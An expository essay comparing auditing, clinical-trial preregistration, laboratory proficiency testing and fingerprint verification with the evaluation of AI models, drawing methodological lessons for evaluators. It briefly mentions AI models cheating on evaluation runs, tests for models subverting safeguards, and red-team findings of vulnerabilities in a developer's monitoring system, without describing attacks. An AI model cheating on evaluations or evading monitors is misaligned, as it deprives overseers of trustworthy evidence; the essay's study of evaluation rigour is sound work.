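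The most contested change removed a requirement for independent review. Under the 2024 version, firms that audit more than 100 listed companies would have had to have at least one independent person examine how they judged their own quality control. Ho describes the dispute in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*. Some firms said they struggled to find qualified people. The PCAOB's chairman, Jim Logothetis, argued that this person would have reasons to avoid challenging the firm, which would choose, pay and possibly dismiss them. In July, before the board voted, Jeffrey Mahoney argued on behalf of its investor advisers that effective quality control needs some form of independent challenge and that the PCAOB had overstated the cost. Board member George Botic would have preferred to consider keeping the requirement for the five largest firms, for which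 he doubted that cost was a serious obstacle.

Logothetis identified a real weakness, but it does not show that the check was worthless. The PCAOB requires engagement quality reviewers even though they usually work for the firm whose audit they review. A reviewer with mixed incentives might hesitate to tell the firm to give up a valuable client, but can still catch honest mistakes, which nobody at the firm has much reason to defend. AI developers that pay their own evaluators are in a similar position.

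The SEC removed four of the PCAOB's five board members, appointed Logothetis and sharply cut board members' pay. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 enforcement actions against auditors by the two regulators in 2025, down from 58 the year before. Total penalties fell by 66 percent to $17.9 million. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that Logothetis now plans to have inspectors spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality control systems. This could help inspectors find the common cause of many errors, but it could also leave the PCAOB with less direct evidence of whether good systems produce good audits.

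### What inspectors count as a deficiency

PCAOB inspectors examine firms' general practices and read the files of selected audits. They inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients annually and other firms at least once every three years. Part I.A of the inspection report covers the most serious faults in individual audits, where the inspectors think the firm issued its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it.

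The company's accounts may still be correct. If Alder's auditors had never tested the December invoices, their opinion would be deficient even if every invoice had the right date. In the terms used for AI evaluators, the opinion would be unsupported, which is a quality failure, but not necessarily wrong. The published rate also includes both audits where the team skipped a necessary test and audits where it did the test but could not prove it. Better record-keeping could therefore lower the rate without changing how auditors test accounts.

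For the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the Part I.A rate was 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023 and 20 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It had been 12 percent in 2020. According to Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026), the rate fell to 8 percent in 2025, with Deloitte and EY at 5 percent, PwC at 9 percent and KPMG at 13 percent.

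Smaller firms tend to do worse. The rate for all inspected firms rose for several years to 46 percent in 2023, then fell to 39 percent in 2024, according to the PCAOB, which reported further improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025. BDO USA and Grant Thornton, the next two large firms, still had rates in the 30s that year, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*. Inspectors also examined a separate group of audits, those of brokerage firms, and found faults in 66 percent of the ones they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

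### Why these rates do not describe all audits

Inspectors pick some audit files at random but choose most by risk. For example, they look for companies in struggling industries or ones that have just completed a complicated acquisition, according to the National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*. Choosing by risk is a sensible way to find bad audits, but the files selected this way give a poor estimate of how many there are overall.

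A firm's published deficiency rate depends on which audits inspectors select, so it can fall even if the firm's work stays the same. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits. One hundred are risky, and 30 percent of those are deficient. The other 900 are ordinary, and 5 percent of those are deficient. The firm has 75 deficient audits in total, or 7.5 percent. If inspectors read 50 risky files and 10 ordinary ones, they should expect to find about 15.5 deficient audits, or 26 percent. If they read 30 of each the next year, they should expect 10.5, or 17.5 percent, which is about a third lower.

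A change in the Part I.A rate may reflect a change in which audits are selected, how strictly inspectors judge them, or the audits themselves. The fall in 2025 is too large to attribute to chance. Inspectors put 18 of EY's 64 audits in Part I.A in 2024 and three of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates a 1 in 6,000 chance that random variation explains EY's improvement, and 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four together. It leaves open whether the cause was better auditing, different inspection methods or a change in the regulator's attitude.

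Canada's audit regulator found significant faults in 34 percent of the files it inspected in 2023, 24 percent in 2024 and 23 percent of 120 files in 2025 (CPAB, 2026). Fault rates fell in both Canada and the United States in 2024, which fits with firms having adopted better methods. But in 2025 Canada's rate barely changed, while the Big Four's rate in the United States more than halved. This is some reason to suspect that part of the American fall came from the inspections. The evidence is weak, though, because the Canadian figure also covers smaller firms and the two regulators may count different faults.

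A separate rate for the randomly chosen files would resolve much of this uncertainty if there were enough of them. Inspectors of AI evaluations should include a random sample from the start and publish its results separately. Otherwise, the first published error rate will mostly reflect which evaluations looked suspicious.

### Whether inspection improves audits

Two academic studies provide better evidence for Claim B because they compare auditors who faced different inspections. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some countries let PCAOB inspectors in, and others, including China at the time, kept them out. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed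 fewer signs of manipulating profits.

This comparison is useful because the foreign auditors worked under the same PCAOB standards whether or not inspectors could visit. But countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways that affect auditing, such as how strictly their own regulators enforce the law. An increase in warnings also does not necessarily mean that they are more accurate, since a nervous auditor might issue too many.

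*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) examined audits of internal controls, the safeguards a company uses to prevent errors in its accounts. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of controls, the firm afterwards gave adverse opinions to more clients whose accounts proved to be misstated, where such an opinion was probably right. Audit fees rose too, which suggests the firms did more work.

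Both studies provide stronger evidence for outside inspection than for documentation or internal review. Documentation still matters because inspectors who arrive months later can only judge work that left a record. The studies suggest that records reduce errors when a competent outsider may read them and the auditor faces consequences for what the outsider finds. Requiring AI evaluators to keep complete transcripts would probably have a much smaller effect if nobody asked to see them.

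### What Enron's auditors missed

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts each year.

Part of the overstatement involved Chewco, a partnership Enron had used to keep another partnership's debts and losses out of its own accounts. Accounting practice at the time allowed this only if outside investors had put at least 3 percent of the capital at risk. But under a side agreement, Enron had supplied cash to secure much of the supposedly outside money. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that Enron had withheld this agreement from the auditors.

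If that is right, an experienced stranger could have read a complete file on Chewco and agreed with Andersen's conclusion, because the document that would have shown the error never reached the file. A reviewer would have needed a reason to be suspicious, and then evidence from someone outside Enron, such as the bank that had lent the money. AI evaluators face the same problem when a developer tells them which safeguards were running or what went into the training data.

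Andersen also had a warning from Carl Bass, who belonged to a group that advised the firm's audit teams on difficult accounting questions. Bass objected to how Enron accounted for some other partnerships, but the Houston team went ahead anyway. In 2001, Andersen took him off Enron matters after the client complained about him. AS 1215 would now require the team to document the disagreement and how it was resolved, and AS 1220 would require the engagement quality reviewer to read the record of consultations on contentious matters like this one. These rules make an objection harder to hide, but the reviewer must still be willing to side with the specialist against an important client.

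In October 2001, as the SEC began to investigate Enron, Andersen's staff destroyed large quantities of documents about the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and although the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, the firm had already collapsed. The present ban on deleting anything from a finished audit file directly addresses this kind of behaviour, though it does more to preserve evidence for investigators after a failure than to prevent the failure.

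### Where AI evaluation differs

Alder, its auditors and any inspector use the same accounting rules to decide whether a sale belongs in December or January, and the auditors can express the size of an error in dollars. Apollo has to judge whether strong tests fail to bring out subversion in OpenAI's models, but no accepted standard defines a strong test. Auditors face similar questions when they assess estimates, such as how much an insurer should set aside for future claims. In 2025, inspectors found faults at EY in areas that included insurance reserves. Much of AI evaluation is more like assessing these estimates than checking invoices, so it would need more explanation in the file and a more knowledgeable reviewer.

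Auditors also have a long record of failures to learn from. Alder's team knew to look at December's invoices because many companies have inflated their sales in this way. When a company later corrects its accounts, people can ask why the auditor missed the error, and DeFond and Lennox could use misstated accounts to check whether auditors' warnings were justified. AI evaluators have the corrections to SWE-bench and FrontierMath, but these concern faulty tests. They have far fewer confirmed cases in which an evaluator called a model safe and it later proved unsafe. Without such cases, it is hard to know which procedures matter most or whether a new one works.

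Financial auditors have more leverage to get access than AI evaluators do, and an AI version of the PCAOB, which some people have proposed, would most need to address this difference. American law requires listed companies to have an auditor, and an auditor who cannot get enough evidence can refuse to give a clean opinion, which would alarm the company's investors and lenders. PCAOB rules also require the auditor to cooperate with inspectors. SecureBio had no comparable leverage when it got four days with OpenAI's Astra instead of the agreed five. It could report that it had run out of time, but OpenAI did not need its approval to release the model.

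## Registered plans and reporting checklists in medical research

Medical researchers who run clinical trials must deposit a dated plan in a public registry before they know the results, a practice called preregistration. An audit team, by contrast, keeps its plan private and can change its tests as it learns more. When the researchers write up the trial, they follow a checklist of what the article must disclose. Both practices address a problem that AI evaluators also have, since they usually see their scores before deciding how to present them.

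### How preregistration works

Suppose researchers test a drug for heart disease. They could measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure or nights in hospital, each after a month or a year. Researchers call these measures outcomes, and the primary outcome is the main one the trial is designed to test. If the drug does nothing and the researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, each has a 5 percent chance of looking statistically significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the researchers then present a lucky outcome as the primary outcome they had planned, they have switched outcomes. If they also leave out the other 19, they have reported selectively, and readers can't tell that they measured 20.

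A registry stores a trial's plan with its date, so anyone can compare the plan with the published article. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000. Each entry must give the trial's purpose, its design, who can take part, and its primary and secondary outcomes. According to *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022), by 2005 a committee of leading medical editors required registration as a condition of publication.

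The same errors are easy to make in AI evaluation. The hypothetical model breaks into a practice website on 20 percent of attempts. If an evaluator runs the fifty-website test on it five times, with one attempt per site, and publishes only the lowest score, the published score will be about 13 percent on average.

Preregistration is also easier to evade in AI evaluation than in medicine. An AI evaluator could run a test in an afternoon, look at the scores and register a plan to suit them that evening. A medical team can't secretly do the same with a trial that follows 5,000 patients for three years. A registered plan for an AI test therefore needs a second dated record, such as the developer's log of when the evaluator first used the model.

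### How a reporting checklist differs

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for the article that researchers write after a trial. It dates from 1996, with an expanded version in 2001. Authors who follow it fully define the outcomes they chose in advance, explain how and when they measured them, and report any change to the outcomes after the trial began, with reasons. They also include a diagram showing how many patients entered the trial, dropped out and reached the final analysis. The equivalent in an AI evaluation would be a count of the runs started, lost to crashes, discarded and scored.

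Preregistration commits researchers to choices before the results are known, and CONSORT has them disclose their choices afterwards. The two work best together. Without a dated plan, nobody can contradict researchers who switched outcomes and claim that nothing changed. If there is a plan but no full report, readers know what the researchers intended but not what they did. Following CONSORT also does not make a trial good, just as North's complete records did not make its conclusion right.

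### Large heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Each trial tested a drug or dietary supplement in adults and cost more than $500,000 a year. Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, so unpublished failures are unlikely to distort the paper's findings much.

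| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose their primary outcome at the end, close to half of the 25 trials might have looked successful, not far from the earlier rate of 57 percent.

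Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so the timing fits anything else that changed around 2000 equally well. Tougher comparison treatments are a less likely explanation, because researchers used a placebo in about the same share of trials in both periods (60 and 64 percent). But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials.

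Many of the later trials were also probably registered after they had started. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry preceded publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Teams that registered late had still declared an outcome before publishing, but some could have seen early data first.

Fewer positive results also do not necessarily mean fewer errors. A trial that misses a real benefit is wrong too, and Kaplan and Irvin had no independent way to tell which drugs worked. One would expect this pattern if registration had stopped researchers from picking outcomes that were positive by chance, but it is moderate evidence at best that medical findings became more accurate.

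### Trials that switched outcomes despite registration

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined whether registration had prevented outcome switching by comparing published articles with their registered plans. It covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as CONSORT supporters. For each trial, one researcher listed the outcomes in the original plan and looked for them in the article, a second checked the list, and a senior academic repeated the work.

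They found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 trials, or 87 percent. Authors had correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and had added 365 new outcomes without saying so, an average of 5.4 per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan, but this took the team one to seven hours per trial. A doctor deciding what to prescribe is unlikely to spend that long on one article.

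COMPare shows that registration made these trials reviewable (Claim A), because outsiders could use the dated plans to identify 58 misreported trials. The result for error rates (Claim B) is less encouraging, because registration did not stop researchers from departing from their plans or make them disclose it. The 87 percent figure does not measure how many trials reached wrong conclusions, since the team counted every undeclared departure, including harmless ones, and did not assess whether each one made the treatment look better. A review of earlier research that Goldacre and colleagues cite comes closer to answering that. Eight of the studies it covered examined how switching outcomes affected statistical significance, and switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

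COMPare had no comparison group of unregistered trials either, so it can't show whether switching would have been more common without registration. Registered plans, like audit files, need somebody to read them, so an AI evaluator's plan should have a named reader with time set aside to compare it with the final report.

### Registered Reports in psychology

Some journals assign that job to peer reviewers, who start before any data is collected. In this format, called the Registered Report, authors first submit their question, methods and planned analysis. Reviewers can ask for changes, and the journal then commits to publishing the article whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly. After the study, reviewers check the finished article against the plan but can't object to methods they already approved. Authors therefore have much less reason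 to look for a positive result.

Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and 152 ordinary articles. According to Chambers and Tzavella, authors failed to confirm that hypothesis in 56 percent of the Registered Reports and 4 percent of the ordinary articles. The 4 percent figure would imply that psychologists' hypotheses are right 96 percent of the time, which is hard to believe.

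The comparison still can't show how much of the gap comes from the format. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors may test riskier hypotheses when they know a journal will publish their work whatever the results, and that the format may attract unusually careful researchers. The subject matter may differ too. An early collection of these articles, described in *Registered Reports*, consisted of attempts to repeat earlier studies, and researchers may be more likely to repeat studies they already doubt.

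The format also combines a dated plan, expert review and a promise to publish, and the comparison can't separate their effects. In psychology, some comparisons find fewer positive results in studies that were only preregistered, and others find no difference. Much of the benefit plausibly comes from review before the work starts, when researchers can still change a bad design. A registry would have accepted North's plan to allow only one attempt per website, but a competent reviewer could have asked the reason for the limit.

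### The surgical safety checklist

Journals and registries mostly govern how researchers describe their work. Surgeons have tried a checklist for surgery itself, and researchers could measure its effect by counting deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity at the start and counts the sponges at the end.

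*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the rate of serious complications from 11 to 7 percent. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made a similar comparison across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

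Supporters of the checklist argue that many Ontario teams did not really use it. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had volunteered and trained their staff. Ontario's hospitals had to report checklist use to the government and reported nearly perfect compliance, but teams could complete the form without stopping to talk.

Sceptics argue that the first study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements could have contributed, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. The eight hospitals also had more room to improve, and the fall in deaths was statistically significant only among those in lower-income countries.

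Both studies are consistent with a modest benefit. After adjustment for differences between patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of death in Ontario ran from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. That rules out anything like the near-halving of deaths in the first study, but not a reduction of 10 percent, which would save about seven lives per 10,000 operations. Both studies compared periods before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, so neither can establish whether it reduces deaths. Assigning hospitals at random to adopt the checklist earlier or later would have provided better evidence.

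The dispute matters for AI evaluators because mandatory checklists will probably be introduced as Ontario's were, with organisations certifying their own compliance. A form with a box for "analysis code checked" might not have prevented METR's curve-fitting mistake, since somebody could have ticked it without testing the code. Requiring evaluators to attach the test output would make a false tick much harder.

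### PREP-Eval, a registered plan for AI evaluations

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts preregistration to AI evaluation. Its protocol has six phases, with registration at the end of the third. Suppose North uses the protocol to repeat its test of whether a model can break into websites.

In the first phase, North states the test's purpose, which is to help a developer decide whether to release the model without extra restrictions on hacking. For this purpose, North chooses to measure the share of the fifty practice sites that the model breaks into within ten attempts, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. North also lists its staff, computing budget and deadline, along with risks such as the model attacking a real website. Because North has to connect the measure to the decision, it has a good chance of noticing that a real attacker can keep trying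 after ten attempts.

In the second phase, North compares existing ways to test hacking ability, justifies its choice of practice sites and specifies the analysis. It will count a site as broken into if the model retrieves the secret file. In the third phase, it drafts a timetable, circulates the whole plan for comments and deposits it in a repository that records the date.

North begins the fourth phase with a pilot on five sites and finds that one of them crashes whenever the model logs in. It fixes the site, records the change and runs the full test. The model retrieves the file from 45 of the 50 sites. In the fifth phase, North explores the data before doing its planned analysis, and finds that on six sites the model used a password that North's staff had left in the test environment by mistake.

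Under the registered rule, the score is 45 out of 50, or 90 percent. If North counts the six suspect sites as failures, the score is 39 out of 50, or 78 percent. If North drops those sites, it is 39 out of 44, or 89 percent. North publishes the planned result first and then the other two, labelled as analyses it added later. In the sixth phase, North draws its conclusions, reviews what went wrong and decides whether to retest the six sites. It then completes the registration with a report that explains every departure from the plan.

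Registration helps here because a reader can see that North did not choose the 90 percent figure after comparing all three. It does not show which figure is best, and it played no part in finding the stray password, which somebody found by looking through the data. The protocol requires evaluators to look through the data but cannot make them do it well. Carro and colleagues apply PREP-Eval to six cases, including a customer service agent and a choice between two face recognition systems. The cases illustrate how to use the protocol but do not test whether evaluators who use it make fewer mistakes.

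A public plan could reveal the test items to the developer or end up in a model's training data. Researchers submitting Registered Reports can deposit their plans under a temporary embargo, and AI evaluators could do the same. Lack of time is a harder problem. A team with four days, as SecureBio had, could probably register a page with its question, scoring rule and number of attempts, but not circulate a full plan and wait for comments.

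### Guidelines for randomized trials of AI

Some AI evaluations closely resemble medical trials. Researchers randomly choose which participants get access to an AI model, then compare how well people with and without it do a task, such as planning a laboratory procedure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such studies. Under the fourth, researchers should register the protocol and analysis plan, report whether they followed them, and document and justify each departure as it happens. They should also attach a completed checklist from CONSORT-AI, a version of CONSORT with 14 extra items for trials of medical AI, or from SPIRIT-AI, which covers trial protocols.

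Other guidelines deal with errors that a registered plan would not prevent. For example, people in the comparison group, who are not given the model, may secretly use a free chatbot. Suppose access to a model raises the success rate from 30 to 50 percent, and a fifth of the comparison group uses one anyway. That group's success rate becomes 34 percent, and the measured effect shrinks from 20 points to 16, which makes the model look less dangerous than it is. To limit this, the guidelines recommend activity logs and restrictions on access. They also recommend that graders not know who had the model, and that researchers use the same version of the model throughout the study.

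Under the strictest guideline, researchers who claim a new effect should require a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, so that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than once in 200 trials. For an effect of 0.35 standard deviations and an 80 percent chance of detecting it, this raises the number of people needed from about 130 per group to about 220. The rule reduces false alarms, but researchers who follow it without recruiting more people will miss real dangers more often, which may be the worse mistake in a safety test.

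Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, a limitation acknowledged in the guidelines themselves. According to the guidelines, registration also gives weak protection against selective reporting unless researchers disclose all their outcomes. COMPare led to much the same conclusion.

### Whether exploratory testing can be registered

Many evaluators, especially red-teamers, do not know what they will test until they have seen how the model behaves. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a similar objection to COMPare, writing that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that nobody can design a trial perfectly at the outset.

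Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes if they declare the change. They had added two outcomes at the end of their own study and declared that these were not in the original plan. PREP-Eval similarly lets evaluators adjust their plans after a pilot or a first look at the data, if they explain the changes in the final report.

This reply answers the objection that registration forbids exploration. It is less convincing about the work involved, because a red team that changes direction every hour would soon have a list of departures longer than its plan. A running log would take less effort and be more useful to reviewers.

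A missing plan also matters more for some findings than for others. OpenAI can confirm each vulnerability that METR and Redwood Research found in its monitoring system by repeating the attack, whether or not anyone predicted the vulnerability. A claim about how often an attack works is less reliable without a plan, because red-teamers naturally report the attacks that worked best.

One of PREP-Eval's worked cases is a search for prompts that make GPT-3, an older language model, produce false statements at a high rate. Suppose a red team running a similar search tries 200 prompts ten times each, and the true rate of false answers is 5 percent for every prompt. About two of the 200 will produce three or more false answers by chance, and the team may report finding prompts with a failure rate of 30 percent. The team didn't need a plan to search for those prompts, but before publishing a rate,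 it should register the two prompts and the scoring rule, then run each prompt another 100 times.

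## Testing forensic and laboratory examiners against known answers

A registered plan and a complete report let readers check what an evaluator did. Finding out how often the evaluator is wrong requires testing the evaluator on cases with known answers, which laboratories call proficiency testing. The tester prepares a sample, keeps the correct answer secret and compares it with the examiner's result. With enough samples, the tester can calculate an error rate, which can't be done by inspecting audit files or comparing articles with registered plans.

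### What accreditation requires of a laboratory

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body sends assessors to a laboratory and, if they are satisfied, formally recognises it as competent to do particular tests. *Laboratory accreditation*, from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, lists what this competence depends on, including trained staff, calibrated equipment, valid test methods, proper sampling, accurate records and measurements that trace back to national standards. Laboratories must also keep a documented quality system and regularly audit themselves and take part in proficiency tests, according to *ISO/IEC 17025*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN.

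Suppose a laboratory measures lead in drinking water. An outside organiser sends it a bottle that contains 10 micrograms per litre, without revealing the figure. Competent laboratories' results for such a sample typically have a standard deviation of 1 microgram. The organiser then calculates a score:

z = (x − X) / σ

The laboratory's score is (x − X)/σ, where x is its result, X is the true value and σ is the standard deviation. If X is 10 and σ is 1, a laboratory that reports 12.4 scores 2.4. By convention, organisers accept scores between −2 and 2, treat scores between 2 and 3 in either direction as a warning, and expect the laboratory to investigate anything larger. A laboratory with perfect notes and a contaminated reference solution could pass a review of its records, but it would fail this test.

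AI evaluators would struggle most with the requirement to trace measurements back to a standard. A laboratory can check its scales against a weight linked to a national standard through a series of comparisons, but no institute keeps a reference model with a certified ability to break into websites.

### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certifiers of AI companies

Accreditation has reached AI companies less directly. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage the AI it develops, sells or uses. Companies can hire a certification body to audit their system against it. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for those certification bodies beyond the ones that apply to certifiers of any management system. Its co-publisher, IEC (2025), says the standard aims to help certifiers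 demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. According to BSI's British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), this is a new market and the standard includes competence criteria for auditors.

ISO/IEC 42006 covers management systems, not the accuracy of model tests. An accreditation body checks the certifier, the certifier checks the company's management system, and that system governs how the company tests its models. Nobody in this chain has to rerun a test, so a developer could hold a valid certificate while relying on SWE-bench Verified, which has 82 faulty problems. The certificate would still give some reason to expect that a named person at the company has to deal with such faults once someone reports them.

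The American Institute of CPAs, an accountants' body that NTIA quotes, wanted AI auditors to face peer review and inspection too. That would let outsiders examine the auditors' work more closely, but they would still need known answers to count the errors in it.

### How examiners compare fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners have a written procedure, second checks and, more recently, good measurements of their errors. They compare a latent print, left at a crime scene and often smudged or incomplete, with a known print taken under controlled conditions. They look at the overall pattern, the points where ridges end or split, and tiny details such as pores.

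Examiners usually follow four steps, known as ACE-V. In the analysis, an examiner studies the latent print by itself and decides whether it has enough reliable detail to be useful. In the comparison, the examiner puts the two prints side by side. In the evaluation, the examiner concludes that they came from the same person, that they didn't, or that the evidence is inconclusive. In the verification, a second examiner repeats the first three steps.

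The FBI requires no minimum number of matching points. In 2004, however, a supervisor had to approve any identification based on fewer than 12.

### The misidentification of Brandon Mayfield

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a print on a plastic bag of detonators and sent the FBI a digital image. An FBI examiner marked features of the print and searched a database for the most similar prints. One belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. On 19 March, the laboratory identified Mayfield as the source, after a second examiner had verified the match and the unit chief had agreed.

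Spanish police reported on 13 April that their own comparison was negative. The FBI's laboratory responded that it was "absolutely confident", and on 6 May the FBI arrested Mayfield. A court-appointed expert also matched the print to him. On 19 May, Spanish police identified the source as an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left detention the next day, after two weeks.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated the mistake and reported in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) that as many as 10 points in the Madrid print resembled Mayfield's in position and orientation, which is extraordinarily rare. But searching a database of millions of prints makes rare resemblances much easier to find. If the true source is missing from the database, the search still returns the people with the most similar prints, and their prints will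 look more like the source's than those of an innocent suspect whom detectives found some other way.

The Office of the Inspector General also blamed circular reasoning. The FBI had claimed 15 matching points. Daoud's prints later showed that only 10 of them were real features, and the examiner had correctly identified the type of just three. He had coded six of the 15 for the database search, before he saw Mayfield's print:

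| Point | Coded for the search | Described when matching Mayfield | True feature in Daoud's print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ridge ending | Ridge ending | Split |
| 3 | Ridge ending | Ridge ending | Split |
| 4 | Split | Ridge ending | Split |
| 5 | Split | Ridge ending | Ridge ending |
| 12 | Split | Ridge ending | Split |
| 13 | Ridge ending | Split | Ridge ending |

After the search, the examiner changed his reading of four points in the Madrid print, three of them from correct to wrong. The print was unclear enough to allow either reading, and he used Mayfield's print to choose between them. The examiners also explained away visible differences between the prints, such as an obvious mismatch in the upper left, which they attributed to a second touch of the bag without enough evidence.

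The 12-point rule did not help, because the examiner counted 15. One of the investigators' consultants argued that a minimum of 12 would have prevented the error if the FBI had applied it properly, since fewer than 12 points adequately agreed. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the examiners' mistakes would have led to the same result under either kind of standard. The second view seems to me a more plausible prediction of what examiners would do, since the examiner who is inclined to see a match also counts the points.

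### Why verification did not catch the error

The verifier knew that a colleague had already declared a match. He left no notes and declined to be interviewed, so investigators could not reconstruct his reasoning. They found some evidence that he had been careful, such as his decision to wait for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on a screen image. But the unit chief admitted that his respect for the two examiners had biased his own review. He also said that he had not had to settle any disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

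The Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had contributed to the error, partly because the court's expert, who was under no pressure from FBI colleagues, made the same mistake. This makes such pressure a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the influence of the earlier result, because the expert was also reviewing an identification that the FBI had already made.

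Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of wrong identifications. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If they share the same misleading information, the second may miss everything the first missed, and the pair will miss up to 10 percent. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that each checker misses an error, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If p is 10 percent and ρ is 0.5, the chance that both miss the same error is 5.5 percent.

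Hiding the first result from the second checker removes one source of correlation, but some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 wrong identifications involve pairs of very similar prints, and each checker misses 55 percent of those and 5 percent of the other 900, or 10 percent overall. Even without communicating, both checkers will miss about 30 of the similar pairs and two of the others, or 3.25 percent of the total. Adding a third checker would leave about 17 errors, compared with one if all their mistakes were independent.

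AI evaluators have the same problem when they use two language models to mark the same answers, because developers often train models on similar text. A check that uses different evidence, such as running code instead of reading it, is likely to add more than another reader.

### What the FBI changed

*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) reported that FBI examiners by then had to finish and document their analysis of a latent print before looking at any known print. If they noticed something new during the comparison, they had to mark it on a second photograph. This record-keeping makes the work reviewable and plausibly also reduces errors, because an examiner who first reads a feature as a split in a ridge and later as a ridge ending has to leave both readings in the file. METR could do something similar by having staff decide which runs involved cheating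 before anyone calculates how each decision would affect the result.

The FBI also introduced blind verification for cases that depend on a single print. A supervisor gives an unmarked photograph to an examiner from another team, who does not know the first examiner's conclusion. The laboratory sends exclusions and inconclusive results through the same process, so blind verifiers can't assume every case is a match. Investigators had recommended adding decoy prints that do not match, but the FBI found realistic ones took too long to make. Training in ACE-V grew from about four hours to six weeks. All the examiners interviewed for the follow-up had disagreed with a colleague's conclusion at least a few times, which suggests that verification had become more than a formality.

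The laboratory also blind-verified 174 older identifications that rested on a single print from a database search, and confirmed all of them. If it had chosen them at random from a larger set, finding no errors would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 1.7 percent in that set. At that rate, a sample of 174 would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time (0.983¹⁷⁴ ≈ 0.05). This limit assumes that the second examiners would have caught every error.

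### Measuring examiners' errors

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, tested 169 examiners on pairs of prints with known answers. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs from a pool of 744. Examiners wrongly matched prints from different people in 0.1 percent of comparisons and wrongly excluded the true source in 7.5 percent. Only five examiners made a false match, but 85 percent wrongly excluded at least one true source.

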